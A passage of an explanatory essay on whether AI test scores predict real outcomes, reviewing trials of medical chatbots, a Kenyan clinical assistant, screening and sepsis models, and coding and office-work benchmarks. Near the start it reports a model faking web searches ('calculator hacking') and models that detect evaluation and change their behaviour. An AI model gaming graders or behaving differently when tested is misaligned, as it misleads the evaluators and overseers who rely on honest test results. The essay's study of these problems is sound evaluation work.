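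The figure of 73,000 also applies only if the testers draw lots for each patient separately. They may have to draw lots for whole clinics instead, since a receptionist can't easily follow two procedures at once. Patients at the same clinic share doctors, opening hours and local infections, so each additional patient provides less new information. With *m* patients per clinic, each group has to be 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as large, where *ρ* measures how similar patients from one clinic are. If *m* is 500 and *ρ* only 0.001, the factor is 1.5, and each group needs about 109,000 people.

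Measuring one rate is much easier than comparing two. A Swedish study quoted in *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* needed only 2,000 hospital admissions to estimate a rate of about 5 per cent to within one percentage point. This is a good reason to measure something closer to the advice itself, such as how many parents give the wrong dose, when its link to harm is well established.

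### Error by error

Exposure and recognition can also explain why some errors get past several tests in a row. When builders have prepared a model for an exam, the errors it will make with patients occur less often in the exam. The judge in a gamed test can also fail to recognise an error. Williams and colleagues found that one of OpenAI's models used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, a misbehaviour known as "calculator hacking". A judge who counts browser use as a sign of research would reward this.

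A harder problem, noted by Williams and colleagues, is that models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Exposure in the test is then a poor guide to exposure in use, and adding more cases of the same kind won't help. Slow harms, such as a nurse gradually losing the ability to judge urgency without the assistant, become noticeable only after months of use.

The table applies this reasoning to the health service's four tests: the exam (written cases scored against a doctors' key), the rating (the same cases scored by readers), the audit (real patients' actions checked against the doctors' rules) and the follow-up (what happens to real patients, with a comparison group). The entries are judgements about a typical test of each kind, and a different design could change them.

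| Error | Exam | Rating | Audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible falsehood | Likely: the key supplies the right answer | Unlikely: readers may not know the right answer | Likely if patients act on it: their actions break the rules | Only if it harms enough people to separate the groups |
| Wrong key | Unlikely: the key is the judge, unless someone rereads the disputed cases | No: readers never see the key | Unlikely: the rules repeat the panel's mistake | Possible: patients who do as the key says fare worse |
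| Correct answer that people can't use | No: nobody has to act on the reply | Partly: readers may notice jargon, but don't have to act either | Likely: patients do something else | Likely only if the effect on health is large |
| Changed inputs | No, unless the cases include recent patient messages | No, for the same reason | Likely for the patients and months it covers | Possible, if the change affects health enough |
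| Gamed test | Unlikely: the inflated score looks like a good one | Unlikely if the builders trained the assistant to please readers | Partly: practice on written cases helps less, but an assistant can suit the rules without helping patients | Likely for health outcomes, less so for satisfaction |
| Behaviour that differs under test | Unlikely: written cases look like a test | Unlikely: the cases are the same | Possible, if the assistant can't tell the study from ordinary use | Possible, on the same condition |
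| Rare severe failure | Only if testers write cases that provoke it, and then without its rate in use | Unlikely: few cases and weak judges | Unlikely: too few patients | Unlikely in a trial; monitoring a million uses may reveal it |
| Slow harm, such as loss of skill | No: nobody uses the assistant for long | No, for the same reason | Only if it continues for months and also checks people working without the assistant | Only if it lasts long enough and measures the skill in both groups |

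## Whether test scores predict results for patients and clinicians

Medicine is a good field for checking these predictions because researchers have tested several AI assistants on written cases and then with people using them. In one experiment that closely resembles the health service's problem, members of the public described an illness to a chatbot and then decided where to go for help.

### With a chatbot and without one

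In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios in which they were the patient, such as a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. For each scenario, they chose a service on a five-step scale, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, three leading models of the time, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually that of the National Health Service.

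Doctors supplied the reference answers. Three of them revised the scenarios until they agreed unanimously on the right service for each. Four others, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering, and the researchers merged their lists. The study falls between the health service's exam and its audit because real people made the decisions, but nobody was ill and success was measured by agreement with the doctors.

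When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right service in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right service in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The study detected no difference between their choice of service and the control group's. The control group was better at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of getting one right. Yet participants who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend such models for medical purposes, so a satisfaction survey would have wrongly suggested that the model helped.

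The widely quoted fall from 95 to 34 per cent, for naming conditions, is less useful than the fall of about 12 points for choosing a service, which matters more to a patient. Although the second fall was smaller, the chatbots still didn't help people choose. The score for conditions favoured long lists, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Someone who wrote "something is badly wrong with my head" and went to the emergency department would have lost the mark for conditions despite doing the right thing.

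### Where the right answer went

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with over 90 per cent when they were given the full text. To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and the user added symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One user with gallstones didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little room to suggest anything else.

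The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. Another model recommended the Australian emergency number to a user in Britain. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told the first to seek emergency care and the second to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign. That may explain the different advice, which Bean and colleagues treat as inconsistency, but a doctor would have asked the second user how the headache started.

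Users also missed correct answers that the model had given them. The model suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were right. Of the conditions that users finally wrote down, 39 per cent were right, which is scarcely better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. As in the recognition problem from the previous section, the correct answer was often on the screen, but users couldn't tell it from the others.

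### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also checked whether a benchmark would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, which is built from medical licensing exams, and compared each model's score with how its users had done on the matching scenario. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60 per cent. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while its users scored below 20 per cent on the scenario, and overall the models' scores were largely unrelated to their users' results.

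The evidence for a large gap is strong, but the evidence for no relation is weaker because some scenarios had very few matching questions. Tinnitus had six, so a single question moved its score by 17 percentage points. Even a good predictor would look poor with that much noise.

Nor can three models show whether a benchmark ranks assistants correctly, which is what Hardt's defence of benchmarks depends on. The figures are at least discouraging:

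| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one in conversation | Relevant conditions per user's answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |

Llama 3 scored highest when tested alone, Command R+ in conversation, and GPT-4o in the answers users wrote down. Most of the differences in the last two columns are within the margin of error, so the safest conclusion is that a buyer could not have used the first column to choose among the three models.

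Simulated patients were little better at predicting real people's results. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, with instructions to use plain language and no medical knowledge. The simulated patients chose the right service 57 per cent of the time and named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time, well above the human results. They were also far too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right service or all ten chose a wrong one. Their success was weakly related to real people's in choosing a service and unrelated in naming conditions.

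### Splitting the 61 points

Raman and colleagues, whose form for stating a benchmark's assumptions came up earlier, use this study to estimate how much each assumption matters. They start from the models' 95 per cent and relax one assumption at a time:

1. Replacing the doctors' text with a single message in patients' own words lowers accuracy to 83 per cent, a loss of 12 points.
2. Replacing the single message with a conversation lowers it to 64 per cent, a loss of 19 points.
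3. The users' final answers are right in 34 per cent of cases, which leaves 30 points for what patients do with the advice.

This calculation led to their estimate that a better benchmark could close only about half of the gap. The individual numbers are not very reliable.

The 19-point drop in conversation is odd, because a model that can ask questions should learn more than it would from one message. Perhaps a single-message test asks outright for a diagnosis, while a worried person chatting with a model may never ask for one. If so, part of the drop comes from the wording of the test. The 64 per cent figure is also lower than Bean and colleagues' count of conversations in which the model mentioned a relevant condition, which averages about 69 per cent. Using 69 would change the last two shares from 19 and 30 to about 14 and 35. The order of the steps also affects the first two shares,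 but not their total.

The 30 points are what remains after the other two steps, so they include everything that nobody measured separately. In a plain-language account of the work, Raman and colleagues describe them as reflecting whether patients follow the model's advice. But following advice is different from naming a condition, and a model that lists one right condition and two wrong ones is partly responsible when the user picks a wrong one. A developer might recover many of these points by making the model give one clear recommendation. Finding out whether that worked would require a test with people, even though the problem would have been partly in the model.

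The split also measures the distance from a perfect-looking score, but the health service needs to know whether patients do better with the assistant than without it. The control group is more informative about that than any of the three shares.

### When the exam is too pessimistic

In the examples so far, models looked better in exams than they were in use. In a dispute from early 2026, an exam made a model look worse than it was in use. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI had launched that January. They wrote 60 cases, varied the circumstances in 16 ways and collected 960 replies. The tool recommended too little urgency in 52 per cent of the emergencies, including some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

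Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, objected to the test's prompts, which told the model to answer with A, B, C or D, to use only the information in the message, and to choose an option even if it would normally ask something first. They tried five newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 17 scenarios of their own. The models chose the right level of urgency in 63.6 per cent of trials with exam-style instructions, and in 70.1 per cent with messages that sounded like a patient's and no instructions.

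The average hides the most interesting result, which concerns a severe asthma attack. The researchers gave each model the same clinical facts 25 times with the four letters and 25 times without:

| Model | Right with a forced letter | Right in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Two Claude models | 25 of 25 each | 25 of 25 each |

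A tester who used only the forced format would have rejected three models that sent the patient to emergency care every time they could answer freely. These rejections would have been false fails caused by the answer format. The tester would also have ranked the Claude models far above those three, for a reason mostly unrelated to asthma.

This doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test it. It wasn't available in Australia, where they work. When they used the original study's own prompts, the results differed by model and by case. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 versions of both the asthma and ketoacidosis emergencies, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7 of the 16 asthma versions and 9 of the 16 ketoacidosis versions. Removing the instructions from those prompts improved some models' results and worsened others'. The marking also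 differed between conditions. In the exam, the letter a model chose gave its recommendation, but in the patient-style condition, two of the five models being tested read the replies and decided what they recommended.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that a valid evaluation needs conditions that reflect actual use. Their own experiment was a better exam, but still an exam, because two of the researchers wrote the patients' messages and there was no follow-up. An exam can understate what a model knows and still overstate what patients get from it. The models in Bean and colleagues' study also had to pick one of five services when tested alone. If that format lowered their scores, their true ability was higher than 56 per cent, and the figures understate how much of it was lost when people used the models.

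The people in Bean and colleagues' study used models from 2024, and the newer models in the triage dispute were tested without users. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better.

Expertise may help people benefit from a model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians who treat skin complaints each worked through 16 questions with a model. The invitation did not mention that the model was sometimes wrong. Using it made the physicians more accurate but also led to false reliance. Two earlier studies that Bean and colleagues cite were less encouraging. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it. In the other, a language model improved physicians' performance on diagnostic problems only slightly. In both, the AI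 alone did better than the clinicians who used it.

### AI Consult in Kenya

All of these studies used written cases or old images. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, tested an AI assistant during real patient visits. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and often no senior colleague to ask. The assistant, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the medical record as the officer fills it in. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice that the officer may open, and red for a serious concern that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

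*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda had given the tool to a random half of the officers in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which officers had it, checked the records of 5,666 visits for errors. Officers with the tool made 16 per cent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment. The tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one treatment error in about every 14.

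Most of that benefit appeared only after Penda worked to improve how officers used the tool. In the first month, officers often left red alerts unresolved, and treatment errors fell by about 4 per cent, too little to distinguish from chance. Penda then made the software faster, appointed enthusiasts in each clinic to coach their colleagues, and showed officers how often they ignored red alerts compared with others. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40 per cent to 20 per cent. The underlying model was GPT-4o throughout, so testing the model alone would not have revealed this improvement.

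The physicians on the panel often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a visit contained a diagnostic error was 0.23, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement usually makes a real difference harder to detect, so it doesn't account for the reduction in errors. The panel also saw only the records, which is a more serious problem. AI Consult reads the same records and prompts officers to fill the gaps, so an officer who had always asked about allergies but never written the answer down would seem to have improved. The largest reduction, 32 per cent, was in errors of history-taking, where this effect would be strongest. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, took part in the analysis and chose the panel.

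Patients reported almost no difference. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3 per cent of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40 per cent of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who the panel thought had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to look for help elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (8 per cent against 12), perhaps because people who expect an antibiotic are satisfied when they get one.

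### Better notes, similar patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial in the same network. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and analysed the results of 9,347 patients. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days without knowing which group each patient was in. Six Kenyan family doctors then decided whether the treatment had failed, for instance because the patient had come back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or received the wrong prescription.

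Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the control group. The family doctors also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and the AI group's odds of a higher rating were about 1.7 times the control group's for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents these higher ratings as an improvement in decisions.

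That may be right, but the specific decisions Agweyu and colleagues counted don't clearly support it. Officers with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics correctly to patients with a fever, and no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or malnutrition. Some of these groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. Raman and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a 2026 study by Abaluck and colleagues. Health workers thought a language model's help improved their notes, but they became no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

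The trial also shows that professionals may not act on much of the good advice software gives them. The family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 per cent of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of those visits, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in the rest. In 72 per cent of these visits, the family doctors thought the officer's response was unjustified.

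### What the null result shows

The raw failure rates, 2.2 per cent with the tool and 2.0 per cent without it, don't account for where patients were treated. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. If failures are more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw rates make the tool look worse than it is. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics also favoured the tool, though each was very uncertain.

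The 95 per cent confidence interval for that 0.77 runs from 0.55 to 1.08. It just excludes a halving of failures, which Agweyu and colleagues had designed the trial to detect, but it includes a reduction of a quarter or a third, as well as no effect. By the calculation in the previous section, a trial of this size had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent. The result is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit but hardly any evidence against a moderate one.

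A moderate benefit would be worth having. The best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so if the best estimate held for all of them, the tool would prevent about 2,000 failures a year. At the unfavourable end of the range, it would cause about 400 more a year.

Better care might not show in the figures for other reasons. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's account that many patients in primary care have illnesses that clear up by themselves, so even a real improvement in reasoning changes few outcomes. Penda also checks its officers' work regularly, which left less to improve. The trial followed patients for only two weeks, too short a time to see most of the benefit of finding high blood pressure. These explanations are plausible, but someone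 who already believed in the tool could use them to excuse any null result.

Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their abstract, but in the discussion they warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harm and that similar results in the two groups do not establish equal safety. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or were admitted to hospital, far too few to compare.

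Penda still has to decide whether to keep the tool, and it could reasonably keep it on this evidence. Per patient, the model cost about 4 cents and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. A hospital that had to pay a lot for a similar tool, or take nurses off other work to run it, would need stronger evidence.

### Mammograms and sepsis alerts

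AI has done better in breast screening. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every examination, as is standard. In the other group, an AI system first scored each examination for risk, then one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest scores. The radiologists could also see what the system had marked as suspicious. Screening with AI found 29 per cent more cancers and reduced the number of radiologists' readings by 44 per cent.

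Some of the extra cancers found by screening might never have caused harm, so finding more is not enough. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues therefore compared the rates of cancers found between screenings. These were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Chance could explain the difference, but the researchers did show what they had set out to show, that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse. It is still unknown whether fewer women will die of breast cancer.

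The conditions were much easier for the system than those in Bean and colleagues' study. Its inputs were mammograms rather than people's descriptions of their symptoms, which can be incomplete or unclear, so the inputs in use closely resembled those in a test. Radiologists saw the output, and a fixed rule determined what happened to each examination. A test score is probably most likely to predict results in circumstances like these, but the researchers still needed a trial to find out whether it did.

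Even on a narrow task, good test scores don't guarantee good results in use. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, provided hospitals with a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. They measured how often the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, where 0.5 is chance. Epic's own figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83, but in Michigan the model scored 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had it.

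Wong and colleagues discovered this without a trial, by comparing the model's scores with the hospital's records of who had developed sepsis. This was a test against reference answers, using local patients. Another hospital could make the same check before any nurse sees an alert by running the model silently for a few months. Penda's software ran silently for the officers without AI Consult, logging the alerts they would have seen.

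## Whether test scores predict useful software and office work

Software looks like an easier case than medicine. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real programming problems, the model gets the same code and bug report that the project's maintainers had. As Epoch AI explains, two sets of tests then check its repair. The first set failed before the repair and should now pass, and the second passed before and should still pass. A repair that passes both sets seems to be finished work, whereas a hospital that buys a sepsis model still has to find out what nurses do with the alerts.

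### Would the project accept the repair?

A repair to a shared software project isn't finished until a maintainer, one of the people who look after the project, accepts it. A programmer submits the change as a pull request, and a maintainer reads it and either merges it into the project or asks for something better. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported what maintainers thought of AI-written repairs to their own projects.

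METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and one each from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool). These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches (proposed sets of edits) by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR mixed in 47 of the original human-written patches for the same problems and didn't tell the maintainers who had written which.

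In its main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. In a small check of this assumption, maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems and found only one problem for which the tests had rejected a valid repair. The tests therefore seem to have rarely rejected valid patches, although they often passed patches that maintainers would reject.

The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches, although the projects had originally merged all of them. Some of the rejections probably reflect personal taste, since the maintainers rated the average human patch as 90 per cent of the way to being acceptable. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted scored 50 per cent.

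Suppose a model's patches pass the tests on 60 of 100 problems, and maintainers accept 24 of those patches. The raw gap is 36 points. The adjustment raises the 24 to about 35, which narrows the gap to about 25. METR's real averages were close to these invented ones, with a gap of 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have refused roughly half of the patches that passed.

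METR's margins of error understate the uncertainty in the adjusted gap because they leave out uncertainty in the human acceptance rate. With only 47 human patches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 per cent, which in the example would give gaps of about 16 to 30 points. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which were already in their projects, and that would make the gap look too big. But METR favoured the models by telling maintainers to overlook a lack of tests, which projects would normally require.

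### Why maintainers said no

The maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing patches that had passed. Some patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, some fixed the bug but broke something else, and some didn't properly fix the bug.

These reasons matter differently to a buyer, because somebody can tidy up clumsy code, but a patch that leaves the bug in place has failed. The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more patches that passed without fixing the main problem. On many problems where earlier patches had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4's patches failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality.

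Fussiness doesn't explain the whole gap. METR repeated the analysis with a lower bar, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80 per cent of the way to being acceptable. The adjusted scores were still only about half of what the tests gave. (Audits have found faults in the benchmark's tests too, but even a sound test suite says nothing about whether anyone can maintain the code.)

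METR claims only that a 60 per cent score doesn't mean a model can resolve 60 per cent of a project's bugs unaided. It notes that each model had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer normally gets comments and tries again, and that better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that usually run on a pull request. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models might do better.

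### Do developers finish sooner?

A patch that no maintainer would accept can still save time if a programmer can finish it quickly. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR tested this with a randomised trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks in large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

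Over 246 tasks, the developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20 per cent. The developers recorded their screens and noted how long they spent on each task, so they drew the wrong conclusion about AI despite keeping reasonable records of single tasks.

They were generally able to tell long jobs from short ones, as their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time those tasks took. Outside experts were no better at predicting the effect of AI. Economists predicted a 39 per cent time saving and machine-learning researchers 38 per cent.

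In the screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and checking results. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues think the setting contributed to the slowdown, because the developers already knew their projects very well and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. They say the result is compatible with large time savings on small, new projects.

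According to METR's maintainer study, the best models at the time of the trial could solve 40 to 52 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified on their own. Anyone who had predicted the trial's result from those scores would have expected AI to speed the developers up, but the trial measured a slowdown. The confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 per cent slower, so the evidence that AI slowed these developers down at all is fairly thin. There is much stronger evidence against the 20 per cent time saving they thought they had made.

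### When developers refuse to work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a second trial using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

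METR doesn't trust these numbers, because too many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some wouldn't take part. Of those who did, 30 to 50 per cent said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 5 hours out of 20, or 25 per cent. If the developer withholds from the trial four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, six tasks remain and the measured saving is 1 hour out of 12, or 8 per cent.

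METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. One participant didn't finish any of the tasks he had to do without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, so it was hard to tell how long a single task had taken. METR concludes that AI probably saved developers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much more.

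Asking people instead of timing them doesn't solve the problem. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The same workers put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, and METR has doubts about even those figures.

### Twice as many pull requests

Companies often count what their programmers produce instead of running trials or surveys. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Among developers with at least three active months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

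That ratio includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among developers there whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer first adopted AI, and most of the remaining gain came with continued use. The exact figure is uncertain because some stricter methods found smaller increases on adoption that could be due to chance, and because productive people may simply use AI more.

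The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so programmers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet a target. He and colleagues found that new features and bug fixes accounted for more of the extra work than routine maintenance did. They acknowledge that none of this shows what the extra code was worth.

Over the same period, the number of pull requests at the company tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84 per cent.

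The company still merged 85 per cent of pull requests, down from 91, and it didn't have to undo a larger share of them. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But the merge rate is less reassuring when the people who used to reject pull requests have stopped reviewing them. METR's maintainers had to read the patches to find that many were unacceptable.

The gains also depended on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44 per cent in code collections created since 2022 and by 12 per cent in older ones, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. The developers who lost time in METR's first trial were experienced and worked on large, mature projects, so the two studies conflict less than they first appear to.

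### From code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied AI's effects on later stages of software work, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

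The gains shrank at each stage from writing code to releasing software. After adopting all three kinds of tool in the study (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone), developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits, which are saved sets of changes, and 2.5 times as many pull requests. They worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and produced 1.3 times as many releases, the versions of a program that users can install.

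Without agents that work alone, commits rose by 140 per cent, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 30 per cent rise in releases. The usual summary compares releases with a 180 per cent rise in coding activity, which somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't estimate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because these can't release software directly. A release may also contain more improvements than it used to, which a count of releases would miss.

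Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and extra code is a poor substitute for the people who review and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that one can't replace the other at all. If code and effort count equally at some stage and both start at 1, the stage's output is

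*Y* = (½ · *code*⁻³ + ½ · *effort*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If human effort stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21 per cent, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent. A model that scores twice as high on a coding benchmark might therefore make little difference to a team whose reviewers are already busy.

Releases measure what developers do. To find out whether anyone wanted the software, Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. New apps had become more common, to varying degrees across the four, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of them. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they exclude software that companies build for themselves, where AI may be helping more.

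### Judging a whole piece of work

Office work has no equivalent of unit tests, so some evaluators have professionals judge complete pieces of work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, takes this approach with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. People with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a human expert's finished product, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or engineering drawing. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

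Other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled work by the human and the models on 220 of these tasks. The best model at the launch in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. This figure slightly overstates how close the model came to equality, because it counts every tie in the model's favour. If a tenth of comparisons were ties, a model exactly as good as the experts would score 55 per cent. The graders also agreed with one another only 71 per cent of the time, and they could probably sometimes recognise a model's work by its style.

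GDPval is closer to real work than a multiple-choice exam, but it omits much of what surrounds a task in an office. Each request contains all the background the worker needs, whereas an employee often has to find out what the boss wants. The model gets one attempt and can't ask questions. Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded tasks that need a company's own software, a lot of unwritten knowledge or conversations with other people. When they gave a model less background, its results got worse.

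*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses a harder test of 240 freelance projects, including architecture, animation, video games and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, who supplied the brief, the files and their finished work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost 200 dollars. Reviewers compared the AI's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. Detailed scoring rubrics had worked badly in early trials because a design could meet every criterion and still look unprofessional.

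At launch in October 2025, the best AI agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of projects, or about six. Mazeika and colleagues report that reviewers agreed more than 94 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence of careful judging. If two reviewers each accepted 2.5 per cent of the work at random, they would agree 95 per cent of the time, because both would reject nearly everything.

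The index leaves out projects that require talking to the client, work that takes time to evaluate (such as raising a website's position in search results) and some kinds of programming. Leaving out projects that involve talking to clients probably makes the agents look better than they would be in real freelance work. The agents also had no chance to make the changes that real clients ask for, which probably makes them look worse.

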